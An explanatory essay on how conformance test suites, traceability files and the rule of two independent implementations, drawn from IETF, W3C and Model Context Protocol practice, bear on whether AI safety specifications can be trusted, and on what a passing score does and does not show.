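# Conformance test suites and independent implementations as tools of AI standardization

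## AI safety specifications and the case for testing them like internet standards

An AI safety specification is a document stating what an AI product, system, model or organisation must do to claim that it follows a safety standard. Companies, industry consortia and official standards bodies write them. Some govern the messages that AI agents (programs in which an AI model takes actions, such as sending email or editing a database) exchange with other software, and others govern a whole company's risk procedures. Readers who did not help draft a specification need some way to judge whether it deserves trust. Engineers who write internet and web standards have a partial method for judging their own. They check whether separate teams can build working products from the text and get matching results, and they run shared tests on those products.

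*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) traces some of the method's standing to a rivalry between two standards bodies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group that maintains most internet protocols, required working software alongside each proposal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) backed a competing set of network standards, Open Systems Interconnection, for which national delegations negotiated complete formal specifications before anyone had built them. Reconciling so many interests made the specifications very complex, and builders struggled to get their products to work together. By the early 1990s, many of the ISO committees were coordinating their drafting by email over the rival internet protocols.

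*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws on this history to urge standards bodies to develop AI standards through a fast, open and iterative process like those used for the internet and the web. It warns that standards set by corporate platforms will otherwise continue to dominate.

### One requirement, taken apart

Suppose a specification for AI agents contains this sentence:

> The agent runtime MUST write a log entry, giving the tool's name and the time, before it sends a tool call.

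An agent runtime is the program that runs the agent and passes its requests to outside software. A tool call is one such request, for example to send an email. The sentence is a normative requirement, which means that it binds anyone who claims to follow the specification. Examples and background in the same document are usually informative, which means that they help the reader but aren't binding. The sentence also follows the form that *QA Framework* (Dubost, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2005) recommends to editors at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards. It has a subject (the kind of product that must comply), a keyword, and an operation that the product can perform.

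*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines how binding each keyword is in internet documents. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows departures for valid reasons, provided the builder has understood and weighed the consequences, and MAY marks an option. Bradner reserves these words for rules that are needed for products to work together or that limit potentially harmful behaviour. ISO and European standards use "shall" where internet documents use MUST.

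A runtime that a company writes to follow the sentence is an implementation. If the specification's authors offer one to show that the specification can work, it is a reference implementation. If two unconnected companies each write a runtime from the text, with separate code, the results are independent implementations. Interoperability is the ability of separately built implementations to work together correctly. Here it might mean that an auditor's program can merge the logs of both runtimes into one timeline.

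A runtime that always writes the log entry before the agent acts meets the requirement. Conformance means meeting a specification's normative requirements (ISO and regulators usually say "conformity"). A tester could have the agent send an email and then compare the time in the log with the time on the email. Another test might fill the log's disk beforehand and check that no email goes out. A conformance test suite is a set of such tests derived from the specification's normative requirements. Each test also needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether an observed output is correct. For the log entry, a few lines of code would be enough.

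A conformity claim is a statement that a named product meets a named specification. Dubost and colleagues provide a template for one that includes the specification's title and version, the product's name and version, the type of conformance and the date of the claim. They also recommend a checklist on which the supplier marks each feature as implemented or not. A "yes" does not mean anyone has tested the feature.

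### Four kinds of specification

The logging sentence binds a piece of software, but AI safety specifications differ a good deal in what has to conform.

Many AI specifications define message protocols and file formats, which programs use to exchange data. One is the Model Context Protocol, the most widely used format for connecting agents to tools. Another is *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025), a common file format for describing agents. Its conformance test suite checks that sample configurations produce consistent results when they run.

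System controls are mechanisms outside a model that stop it, record what it does or check its permissions. ISO/IEC's draft standard 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), sets requirements for logging events in AI systems. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's partner in this field.) The standard reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification governing agents' access to tools, covers permission checks. Its test kit tests, among other things, that a caller without credentials cannot discover which tools a system offers.

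Requirements on model behaviour concern what an AI model does across open-ended situations. For example, a rule might forbid a model from ever giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) reported an early document in this area, a common format for describing safety tests of models, produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. The format governed how a test's author documents the test, while the tests themselves defined what counted as safe behaviour.

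Finally, a specification can cover an organisation's processes. ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), sets requirements for the system an organisation uses to manage its AI work, so the conforming entity is a company or an agency.

One document can mix these kinds of requirement. The Model Context Protocol consists largely of rules about message format, but its specification also states that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Bucknall and colleagues observe that this places the responsibility on downstream developers and end users. A program can check a message's format by reading the message, but it cannot determine from the messages whether a user understood what they agreed to.

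### Three meanings of "trustworthy"

People who call a specification trustworthy may mean that its text is clear enough to build from, that a given product follows it, or that following it prevents the harm it is meant to prevent. The second is strictly a fact about the product, though it is often what a buyer wants to know. The third is called adequacy.

The logging requirement could fail in three separate ways. First, "the time" is ambiguous. If one team recorded local time and another universal time, both would have followed the sentence, but the auditor's merged timeline would put events in the wrong order. (ISO/IEC's logging draft addresses this gap with a recommended date format and a provision for timestamps that omit the time zone.) Second, even if the wording were clear, a faulty runtime could violate it by writing the entry a moment after the call. Third, even if every product conformed,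 the agent's mistakes would still go unnoticed if nobody read the logs. According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC draft, the value of logs depends on whether people can interpret them and have established processes for acting on them.

*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) builds a similar separation into a method for checking agent protocols. Zheng and Zhang wrote 11 security principles and tagged them to distinguish what a protocol's specification mandates or recommends from what they added. Their checker turns the specification's normative sentences into a formal model, searches the model for violations, and replays any it finds against working software. Software that breaches a mandated principle does not conform to the specification. If software fails only a principle that Zheng and Zhang added, its developers have broken no rule, and any weakness lies in what the specification left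 out.

Engineers already distinguish verification from validation. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) uses "verification" for checks on the product and "validation" for checks on whether the product suits its intended purpose. A product can pass verification even if the requirement it was checked against was poorly chosen.

### The borrowed argument

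A current example of the internet approach in AI is *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026), an open specification for recording the evidence in an evaluation of an AI agent, the claims based on that evidence, and the resulting recommendation to release, review or block the agent. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the specification, writes that "conformance cannot be a proprietary assertion". The project therefore publishes its conformance suite and a set of reference records, so that a second team can build an independent implementation and check its output against them. That second implementation is still on the project's roadmap.

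Bousetouane claims only that a successful check shows that a record is well formed and follows from the evidence supplied with it. The check does not establish that the evidence came from a real run, that the record's conclusions are true, or that the agent meets any legal requirement.

The argument for AI safety specifications in general reaches further. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

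1. The safety requirement is testable.
2. If independent builders reach matching results, the text is clear.
3. An open test suite lets outsiders check a supplier's claim.
4. Conforming systems are safer.

Therefore the specification deserves trust.

The conclusion relies on every sense of "trustworthy", but each premise addresses a different one. Matching results between implementations help show whether the specification is clear, outside checks help show whether a product conforms to it, and the claim about safer systems concerns whether the specification is adequate. All of these depend on testability, because people who cannot recognise a violation can neither compare two implementations nor check a claim.

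A requirement is testable only if different testers, given the same product, reach the same verdict. Real requirements often contain qualifiers that make this difficult. ISO/IEC's logging draft requires timestamps whose accuracy and precision are "as appropriate for the type of the event", so laboratories must agree on what is appropriate before they can test for it consistently. AI models add another difficulty because the same model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards treat a result as reproducible when the measured properties stay stable under controlled variation, even if the outputs differ. Laboratories would then report how much results vary between runs and between hardware configurations. For behavioural requirements, the oracle, which decides whether an output passes, must also be consistent, because a human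 or another model may have to judge whether an answer was harmful.

Internet practice supports the premise about independent builders. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) requires at least two independent, interoperating implementations before the IETF grants a specification its highest status. The premise holds only if the text caused the implementations to match. Two runtimes might both record universal time because both teams read the sentence that way, or because they used the same logging library or asked the same author what the sentence meant. The comparison must also include inputs on which two readings would give different results. Two teams in one city could both record local time, get identical logs, and never discover that the wording was ambiguous.

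To check a supplier's claim with an open test suite, outsiders need access to the version of the product that the supplier sells and a way to run the tests without doing damage. For example, the test program in *OpenPort Protocol* can examine a running system from outside with ordinary web requests and an access token given to the tester. The protocol turns an agent's changes into drafts by default, so the tests can exercise that function without destroying anything.

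It also matters who does the checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard, distinguishes three cases:

- In supplier (first-party) assessment, the organisation that provides the product, or that is itself under assessment, does the checking.
- In customer (second-party) assessment, a person or organisation with a user's interest in the product does it.
- In independent (third-party) assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

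A consultant acting for the supplier and under its control still counts as first-party. A supplier's own declaration that its product conforms is often called self-certification. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, rejects that term because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies, and prefers "supplier's declaration of conformity". The premise about open suites concerns customers and independent assessors, since a supplier can test its own product with or without a public suite.

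The claim that conforming systems are safer is a causal one, and it holds only if the specification covers the behaviour that matters for harm and sets the right thresholds for the place of use. Bisconti and Galisai note that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, so they want general AI standards to define methods and leave the thresholds to each sector. The claim must also hold when products are used together. Zheng and Zhang warn that security properties that hold for each of two protocols can break when the protocols share infrastructure, so evidence that each product is safe alone would not show that an agent using both is safe.

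## Conformance test suites: how they are built and what a pass shows

Engineers build a conformance test suite by extracting the requirements from a specification and restating each one as a claim that is either true or false of a product. They write inputs to test each claim and an oracle to judge the result, decide what counts as a failure, and record which requirements the tests cover. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to outside tools, is a useful example because the project publishes its tests and its reasons for leaving some requirements untested.

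In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, such as a calendar or a search engine, and a client is the part of an AI application that calls them. Many developers build both with a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the protocol's messages. The suite mainly tests these SDKs.

### From a sentence to a verdict

Searching for the word MUST doesn't find every requirement. Model Context Protocol's *new-sep*, a set of instructions for an AI coding agent that drafts the list of requirements, includes an example in which servers SHOULD return standard errors in common failure cases, and a bullet point below that sentence reads "Resource not found: -32602". The bullet contains no keyword, so the agent must record it and the sentence together as one requirement. The agent must ask a person to approve leaving any requirement untested.

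The next step is to turn each requirement into test assertions. In older guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Gray, Goldfine and colleagues, in *Conformance Testing*, describe assertions as statements of behaviour, derived from a standard, that are true of every conforming implementation. A single sentence can yield several. The logging requirement for agent runtimes, for example, yields at least four:

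- The log contains an entry for every tool call.
- Each entry gives the tool's name.
- Each entry gives the time.
- The runtime writes the entry before it sends the call.

A runtime that logs every call too late violates only the assertion about order, so a tester who checked only that log entries exist would miss the error. Some standards include an official list of assertions, and a product that satisfies all of them counts as conforming. Gray and colleagues therefore advise making such a list as complete as possible.

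According to Gray and colleagues, a suite combines legal and illegal inputs with the result that a conforming product should give for each. To test the rule about missing resources, a program can request a nonexistent resource from the server and compare the error code in the reply with -32602. Illegal inputs test whether a product rejects what it should. For example, an MCP client that communicates over the web states the protocol version twice in each request, once in a header and once in the message itself. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a third-party MCP library's report on the official suite, lists a check for requests in which the two versions differ. The server must reject such requests with HTTP status code 400.

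In both examples the oracle compares one number with another, which is rarely possible in tests of what an AI model will say.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP) conformance suite, breaking a MUST in the specification produces a failure and breaking a SHOULD produces a warning, while a MAY gets no check. The warning fits the meaning of SHOULD, since a builder may have had a valid reason for the departure that no test could detect. Under MCP's instructions, contributors are also to supply, for each new check, an example that passes and a negative test that should fail. Without the negative test, a faulty check that passed every product would look like a working one.

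### Profiles, levels and extensions

The specification must define what a product has to implement before anyone can compute a score. Gray and colleagues call the part that does this the conformance clause. It may divide the specification into profiles and levels. A profile is a subset containing everything a particular community of users needs. Levels are nested, so Level 1 is a core that every product must implement, Level 2 adds features to it, and the highest level is the whole specification.

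Suppose a logging specification for AI agents had profiles for hospitals, banks and schools, with three levels in each. Suppliers could claim conformance to any of nine subsets. A hospital offered a "conforming" runtime would need to ask which subset it conformed to, because a Level 1 product might record which tools an agent used but not which patient records it opened.

A standard can also mark features as optional. A supplier may leave an optional feature out, but must follow the specification if it includes the feature.

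Suppliers often add their own features. Strict conformance forbids all such extensions, and the standard for the programming language Ada required it. Most standards are more lenient and typically allow extensions that leave the existing functions unchanged and working correctly, provided the documentation marks them as extensions. Some have a register of recognised extensions, which may later enter the standard.

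The choice between strict and lenient conformance can affect safety. For example, a supplier might add a "quick action" feature to its agent runtime that contacts outside software without writing to the log. Strict conformance would rule out the feature. Under lenient conformance, the supplier could argue that a quick action isn't a tool call and that its ordinary tool calls still meet the logging requirement. A test suite built from the standard would be unlikely to settle the argument, because its writers would not have known about the feature.

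### SEP-2484: no final status without a test

Developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) change it through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). SDK maintainers used to implement accepted proposals from the English text and hope that others had read it the same way. Tests came later, if at all, and sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant SDKs disagreed. SEP-2484, which MCP's proposal index dates to 27 March 2026 and lists as final, responds to this problem.

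Under SEP-2484, a proposal that changes observable behaviour cannot become final until the project has a test scenario and a traceability file for it, and the proposal's reference implementation passes the scenario. Behaviour is observable if another program could detect it, for example in a message's content, an HTTP status code or the exit code of a local process. The rule exempts proposals that were already final, as well as those about governance, general guidance, or security recommendations that concern only how developers harden their software internally.

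The traceability file must have a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT. Each row names a check or gives a reason for having none. Authors may exclude a requirement because the test software can't yet exercise the behaviour, in which case the row should link to an entry in the project's issue tracker. They may also exclude it because the messages between products would never reveal a violation. If all of a proposal's requirements are unobservable in this way, it needs no test at all. The mcpkit report reproduces the official data, which includes rows like these:

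| Requirement | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A server must reject a request whose version header disagrees with the message | Checked |
| A client connected to a local server must send a notice to cancel a request | Excluded because the suite can't yet test such clients |
| A client must keep its refresh tokens (credentials for renewing access) confidential | Excluded because messages don't reveal how a client stores them |

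Each proposal has a sponsor, usually a maintainer, who guides it through the process. The sponsor decides what counts as a normative requirement and confirms that the file lists them all, but the maintainers of the test repository review the test code. SEP-2484 rejected letting those maintainers judge whether a proposal has enough tests, because nobody had elected them to approve changes to the specification. This arrangement is better at ensuring that every requirement has a row than at ensuring that every check is thorough, since a check that tries one easy input still fills its row.

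When a test and the specification's text disagree, the text prevails and the developers treat the test as a bug. Without this rule, someone could change the protocol by editing a test. An implementer who thinks a test is wrong opens an issue that cites the relevant text. Once a test maintainer labels the test as disputed, it stops counting towards SDK ratings until the project fixes the test, clarifies the text or rejects the complaint. If the two sides can't agree on what the text means, either can ask the protocol's Core Maintainers for a ruling. Ratings use a pinned release of the suite, so a newly added test does not immediately lower an SDK's rating.

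The project already required a reference implementation before SEP-2484, and the proposal explains why this was not enough. A reference implementation proves that developers can build a feature, but it represents only one valid interpretation of the specification. A maintainer working in Rust learns little from a TypeScript implementation about whether the Rust code is correct, because nothing in the TypeScript code separates the many choices its author was free to make from those the specification requires. A test identifies which behaviour is required. If the maintainer disagrees with the result, the dispute may expose an ambiguity in the specification.

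The rule still requires only one implementation and a test. The current Model Context Protocol guidelines require text detailed enough for "independent, interoperable implementations", but "SDK implementations are not required for Final". SEP-2484 notes that a proposal's author is often the best person to write the test, because writing it exposes ambiguities while they are still easy to fix. But one person may then write the text, the reference implementation and the test. If that person didn't specify in the text whether times are local or universal, the implementation would still pass, and no second team would have had a chance to reveal the omission.

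### SDK tiers and the July 2026 revision

MCP uses the suite to rate its SDKs. *SDKs Tiering System* (SEP-1730; Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed three tiers. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, a Tier 1 SDK must pass 100% of the applicable tests and a Tier 2 SDK must pass 80%, while Tier 3 has no minimum. The tiers also cover maintenance. For example, Tier 1 maintainers must resolve critical bugs within seven days and Tier 2 maintainers within two weeks. Maintainers assess their own SDK and submit evidence, and a working group decides the tier. The group may demote an SDK whose tests fail continuously for four weeks.

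The percentages leave out disputed tests, tests for experimental features, and tests marked as pending or skipped. They also leave out tests of compatibility with older versions, unless the SDK claims to support those versions. No tier requires protocol extensions, such as the one for long-running tasks.

The suite also tests something slightly different from what users run. In Harper and Weinberger's original plan, each SDK's maintainers write an example server with prescribed tools, such as one named "say_hello" that returns a line of text, and a test program calls those tools. A developer can still build a faulty server with a Tier 1 SDK. Carleton (2026), who drives the testing effort, was due to speak at a conference in September 2026 to introduce hosted tests that developers can run on their deployed clients and servers.

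According to Carleton, the MCP revision released on 28 July 2026 was the first to require conformance tests for new proposals. It was a demanding first case because it removed the opening handshake and session identifiers that earlier clients and servers relied on. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that all four Tier 1 SDKs (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) supported the revision on the day it was released.

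The result shows that maintainers can carry out a major change in several languages at once. It is harder to tell how much the suite contributed, because the tier rules already required Tier 1 SDKs to support new features by release day. The result is also weak evidence that a stranger could build a working product from the text alone. Carleton, for example, leads the authorisation work in both the TypeScript and Python SDKs, so those two might agree on a point that the text leaves unclear.

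Results for two other SDKs, Ruby and PHP, show how much a percentage can leave out. The Ruby figures come from a Model Context Protocol blog post, and the PHP figures from Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*.

| SDK and date of assessment (2026) | Server scenarios passed | Client scenarios passed | Resulting tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby, March | 25 of 30 | Not tested | 3 |
| Ruby, July | 30 of 30 | 24 of 24 | 2 |
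| Ruby, August | 67 of 67 | 50 of 50 | 1 |
| PHP, August | 67 of 67 | 10 of 50 | 3 |

The Ruby SDK had a perfect server score in both July and August, but the August score covered more than twice as many scenarios. The July version implemented only older revisions of the protocol, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement of its release. Harper and Weinberger suggested that SDKs display their scores as badges, such as "90% MCP Compliant". Such a badge is hard to interpret unless it gives the revision and the version of the suite. *Conformance evidence*, a file that accompanies another MCP package, does give the exact version of the test program, and it describes its contents as "reproducible evidence, not certification".

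The PHP SDK's example server passed everything, but its client failed 40 of 50 scenarios. Of those failures, 38 concerned authorisation, which is how a client gets permission to use a server. The maintainers had declared these failures in advance and listed them as the first work needed to reach Tier 2.

An 80% threshold weights every scenario equally. With 50 client scenarios, an SDK could fail ten, all of them on authorisation, and still meet the pass rate for Tier 2. Someone choosing an SDK for an agent that handles medical records would learn more from the list of failures than from the tier.

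### The suite that browsers share

Web browsers have an older and much larger shared suite called web-platform-tests. The developers of Chrome, Firefox and Safari contribute to it, and a public dashboard shows how each browser performs on each test. By 2025 the suite contained roughly two million checks. MCP's suite had 117 scored scenarios in August 2026. The two counts are not directly comparable, because one scenario can contain several checks. In mcpkit's results, for example, 30 server scenarios contained 42 checks.

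Many web-platform-tests compare a browser's result with a fixed value, as MCP's tests do. Page layout is harder to test this way, because two browsers can both be right and still draw letters slightly differently. The suite often handles this with two pages that should look identical, one using the feature under test and the other achieving the same appearance by simpler means. The browser draws both, and the oracle compares the images. The test's author doesn't have to specify every pixel, but a browser that draws both pages wrongly in the same way will pass.

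Browser engineers often contribute a test while they build a feature. Engineers at rival companies then run it on their own browsers and can object if they read the specification differently. W3C also uses the results when it decides whether a web specification may advance. In MCP, by contrast, a proposal can become final before a second team has run its test.

Apple's 2024 rules for iPhone browsers with their own engines in the European Union also required a 90% pass rate on web-platform-tests, the browser suite. Like MCP's 80%, this figure doesn't specify which tests a product may fail.

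### Why a pass proves less than a failure

Gray and colleagues call this kind of testing falsification testing, because it can only demonstrate non-conformance. A product that fails a correct test does not conform. But a requirement usually covers every input that a product might receive, and a suite includes only a limited number of them, so a product that passes may still break the requirement on an untested input.

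Suppose a tester checks the logging requirement with 1,000 different tool names and the runtime writes a correct entry each time. Ten lowercase English letters alone can form about 141 trillion names, so the tester is assuming that the runtime treats most names alike. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary software, but the runtime might still write its entries late whenever two agents run at once.

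Gray and colleagues note that confidence grows with the number and variety of inputs. Variety matters more in this case, because one test with two agents might find the fault, while another thousand ordinary names would add little.

A failure also needs interpretation, since the test itself may be wrong. mcpkit passed 25 of the 26 tests in one set and attributed the other result to a known error in the official test. The suite's documentation for version 0.1.16, reproduced on Pkg Stats' *@modelcontextprotocol/conformance*, describes the suite as unstable and a work in progress.

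A product may also fail a test because it lacks an optional feature. The developers of Plain, a web framework, keep a list of official tests they expect to fail, and describe one entry as "a feature gap, not a violation". A failed test proves a violation only if the test follows the text and the requirement applies to that product.

### A perfect score on two requirements out of ten

SEP-2484 mentions the case of a proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions. It treats this as a sign that either the requirements are hard to test or the author of the tests stopped early, and advises the sponsor to push back in the second case. Suppose that each of the two remaining requirements has one check, and that an SDK passes both:

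> Score = checks passed ÷ checks run = 2 ÷ 2 = 100%
>
> Coverage = requirements with a check ÷ all requirements = 2 ÷ 10 = 20%

The SDK would get the same score if it broke all eight excluded requirements. Another SDK that met nine of the ten requirements but broke one that has a check would score 50%, so a buyer who ranked the two by score would choose the worse one. Even the 20% figure overstates how much the suite tests, because each check tries only some of the inputs that its requirement covers.

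The undated mcpkit report allows a similar calculation with real figures. It covers 12 proposals with 159 requirements. The official suite had checks for 79 of them, excluded 78, and did not yet have checks for the remaining two. Eighteen of the exclusions were harmless because they concerned rules that later changes had made unnecessary or moved to an extension. Without those, the suite had checks for 79 of 141 requirements, or 56%.

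Coverage was much lower for some features than for others. One proposal lets servers state how long a client may reuse a stored list of tools and whether different users may share it. The suite's seven checks for this proposal covered whether servers supply these instructions in a valid form. The suite excluded 13 requirements, most of which govern what clients do with the instructions. One of the excluded requirements bars callers with different access rights from sharing a cache of private results. The report marks the proposal "pass", which means only that every requirement due to have a check has one. A client could ignore the instructions and show one user's private results to another without failing any of these tests.

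When a requirement is hidden, test authors can sometimes test for a visible consequence of it. In another proposal, a server gives the client data to send back with its next request, and the server must protect that data against tampering. The suite excludes this requirement because the protection happens inside the server. But it does check that the server rejects altered data, and a server without adequate protection would probably fail that check.

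The suite has no such substitute for the rules on cancellation. When a client closes the connection for a request, the server must treat this as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. The traceability file excludes both requirements because the test program has no way to observe the server after the connection closes.

A person who cancels an AI agent's bulk deletion of files would care a great deal about this rule. The obstacle to testing it is that the test program cannot inspect the files. A tester with access to them could start a slow deletion, cancel it, and count the files a minute later and again an hour later.

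Exclusions may matter more as AI coding agents write more of the software. GitHub (2026) says that the official tests help these agents verify their work on MCP clients and servers, and make that work much easier to check. An agent that revises its code until the suite passes will get feedback only on the requirements that have checks. The traceability file shows which requirements have none, so it is a sensible place for a human reviewer to start.

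## The rule of two independent implementations

A conformance test reflects its author's reading of the specification, so internet and web standards bodies also ask whether a second team has built a working product from the text. That team's code shows how it understood the specification.

### What a mismatch shows

When two companies' agent runtimes log different times for the same moment, the cause may be a bug or the specification's wording. If the specification required universal time, one company has a bug and the text needs no change. If it required only "the time", as in the earlier example, its editor should fix the wording.

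The comparison can also expose omissions in the specification. Suppose both runtimes crash in the middle of a tool call. After restarting, one marks the call as unfinished and the other leaves its log unchanged. If the specification doesn't cover crashes, neither company has made a mistake, but an auditor can't tell which calls went through.

Many protocols have two sides, such as a client and a server. A team that builds both can misread the specification the same way in each, and its client and server will then work together despite the error. Tests that pair one team's client with another team's server are more useful because they can expose such errors. Two teams that each build both sides can run two of these tests, three teams can run six, and *n* teams can run *n*(*n* − 1).

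Matching results from two runtimes don't certify any product. A third company's runtime may still be faulty, and so may the next release of either of the original two.

### The IETF's rule of 1996

The IETF publishes its specifications in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *The Internet Standards Process* (RFC 2026; Bradner, 1996) defined three levels of maturity for them.

A specification entered the IETF's standards track as a Proposed Standard, which usually required no implementation. The steering group could ask for one if the specification affected core internet protocols or might disrupt running networks.

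To become a Draft Standard, a specification needed at least two independent and interoperable implementations "from different code bases" and enough successful use in practice. Bradner defined "interoperable" as functionally equivalent, or interchangeable within the system that uses them. If implementation required a patent licence, each implementer had to obtain one separately. This condition tested whether outsiders could get permission to implement the specification, which clear text doesn't guarantee.

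The top level, Internet Standard, required significant implementation and successful operation.

The requirement for two implementations applied to every option and feature. Any feature that had not been demonstrated in at least two interoperable implementations had to be removed before the specification could advance. The chair of the responsible working group had to document which implementations qualified, how they were tested together, and which features each supported.

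### What an interoperability report contained

These reports varied so much that the IETF later issued advice on writing them. In *Guidance on Interoperation and Implementation Reports for Advancement to Draft Standard*, Dusseault and Sparks (2009) reproduce a one-sentence report listing seven companies, including Cray, IBM and HP. They judged it insufficient because it did not indicate how anyone knew that the companies' products worked together.

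They contrast it with a report on SMTP pipelining, which lets a mail program send several commands without waiting for a reply to each. That report is also little more than a list of seven products, but it adds that the feature had been widely used for some time with no reported interoperability problems. This is better evidence, though it depends on users noticing and reporting problems.

A more detailed report covered RTP, a protocol for carrying live audio and video. For each feature, it recorded a pass or a failure and named pairs of programs that testers had run against each other. One way of sending RTP data failed because no known product implemented it, and it was removed from the specification.

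Dusseault and Sparks also defined independence, saying that different people at different organisations should write the implementations, using different code and protocol libraries. A working group could relax this definition if it had evidence that the implementations worked together mainly because of the protocol's quality rather than shared code or private understandings. When a protocol not yet in use had only two implementations, the report was to give their "genealogy", meaning the libraries or earlier code they came from.

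The report was also supposed to mention any case where clarifications on a mailing list had greatly helped the products work together. Someone who builds an implementation five years later may never find those messages, so the success would be little evidence that the text was clear enough on its own.

Builders had little to gain from a perfect score in these reports. Dusseault and Sparks encouraged them to disclose the features they had left out, noting that there are "no protocol police" to punish them. A supplier seeking a certificate would have a reason to hide such omissions.

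### Why the IETF dropped the report

By 2011, Housley and colleagues observed, the vast majority of specifications on this track became Proposed Standards and never advanced. Their reform, RFC 6410, merged the upper two levels into one, still named Internet Standard, with four criteria:

- At least two independent, interoperating implementations exist, with widespread deployment and successful operational experience.
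- The specification has no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with those already in use.
- It has no unused features that greatly increase the complexity of building it.
- If builders need a licence for patented or otherwise controlled technology, at least two have separately obtained and used one.

The reform ended the requirement for a formal interoperability report, on the grounds that deployment and use are enough to show interoperability.

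Treating widespread deployment as evidence is reasonable for everyday functions, since millions of users will try more combinations than any laboratory. It is less convincing for functions that people rarely use, including many safety functions, which are designed for rare events. An agent runtime might run for years before its log's disk fills up at the moment an agent tries to send an email. Widespread deployment would provide almost no evidence about whether two runtimes handle that case in the same way, but a tester could create it in an afternoon.

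The reform also loosened the rule on features. Under the 1996 rules, a specification had to drop any feature that lacked two interoperable implementations. Since 2011, an unused feature has kept a specification from becoming an Internet Standard only if it makes the specification much harder to implement. A simple emergency-stop command that no product supported could therefore stay in the specification.

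### The 2026 revision

*The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026) is a draft replacement for RFC 2026, RFC 6410 and five related documents. It keeps the four criteria almost word for word, and a Proposed Standard would still usually need no implementation. The draft would make the 2009 guidance on reports obsolete, but it still recommends that guidance to anyone who wants to test interoperability.

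The draft has apparently not become an RFC. In July 2026, version 11 was in last call for comments within the group preparing it, according to the group's document list (IETF, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*). Participants agreed on further changes on 23 July, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026), and the group's mailing list carried no notice of approval up to 17 September.

### Most internet standards never face the test

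Kolkman (2014), in *Characterization of Proposed Standards*, notes that most popular IETF protocols remain Proposed Standards, though many are stable and widely used. Carpenter (2026), in *Some Anachronisms in IETF Standards Process Documents*, repeats the old remark that "The Internet runs on Proposed Standards." Carpenter sees no remaining practical difference between the processes for approving and promoting a Proposed Standard, and suggests merging the two levels. The four criteria would become questions for the steering group to consider where they apply. Every draft would also have to describe its known implementations, in a section that editors remove before publication.

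This history weakens one part of the argument for borrowing internet methods, because the success of internet protocols can't be due to a formal requirement that most of them never had to meet. Independent implementations may still have contributed a good deal to that success, since a widely used protocol often has many of them, whether or not anyone formally documents them. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI specification should therefore check who has implemented it rather than rely on its official status.

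Some engineers want the evidence earlier. *Running Code* (Huston, 2021) describes a proposal at an IETF meeting that one working group should require at least two implementations before it sends any draft forward for publication. Early testing helps because the text is still easy to change. Once thousands of products implement an ambiguous sentence in different ways, any correction will break some of them.

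### W3C's "adequate implementation experience"

W3C's rule is more flexible. Its 2025 Process Document requires "adequate implementation experience" before a specification becomes a Recommendation, W3C's highest status, although it allows exceptions. The experience must show that the specification is clear, complete and relevant enough to the market that independent, interoperable implementations of each feature will be built.

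The Process gives W3C's staff an explicitly non-exhaustive list of questions to consider. The staff consider whether each feature has an implementation, how the group has demonstrated this, and whether independent implementations work together. They also consider whether anyone other than the specification's authors has built one, whether the public can use the results, and whether builders have reported difficulties. Finally, they consider the different kinds of software involved, since a format may need programs that write it as well as programs that read it.

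W3C's working groups usually adopt the criterion of two implementations in their charters or specifications, but it is not in that list, nor is it a fixed rule of the Process. A group must explain how it will demonstrate adequate implementation experience when its specification becomes a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites wide implementation. It may also mark features as "at risk", which lets it drop them later if too few products support them.

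The group responsible for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages, requires two independent, interoperable implementations of each feature. Different parties must develop them, and the two may not share relevant code or derive it from each other. The group counts a preview version if it is publicly available and has included the feature for at least a month.

W3C as a whole has found it harder to agree on what counts as an implementation. According to *Implementation*, a page from a 2024 W3C project on interoperability and independent implementations, differing views have caused conflict, including Formal Objections, W3C's official form of dissent. The project aims to record a shared understanding, but the page is still an outline.

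### Features, whole products and test-only builds

Under the CSS group's rule, a different pair of products can supply the evidence for each feature. No single product has to implement the whole specification. Applied to an imaginary specification for agent runtimes, the rule could produce this result:

| Feature | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Yes | Yes | No |
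| Cancellation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permission checks | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a specification passes because every feature has two implementations, but only Product A has both logging and cancellation. Nobody can then compare how two products log a cancelled call, so any ambiguity in the text on that point will remain. Requiring two products that each implement every feature would expose the ambiguity, but one unpopular feature could then hold up the rest of the specification. A safety specification could reasonably count implementations by feature and add a short list of combinations that two products must also support.

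Standards bodies are wary of programs that exist only for testing. The CSS group excludes any version designed to pass its test suite and not intended for normal use. The IETF's current criteria have a similar effect because they require widespread deployment, which a program that nobody uses can't have. Dusseault and Sparks give the example of Litmus, an automated test client for WebDAV, a protocol for editing files on a web server. Litmus checks whether servers are complete and handle simple cases, but it doesn't show whether any real client implements a feature properly, or at all.

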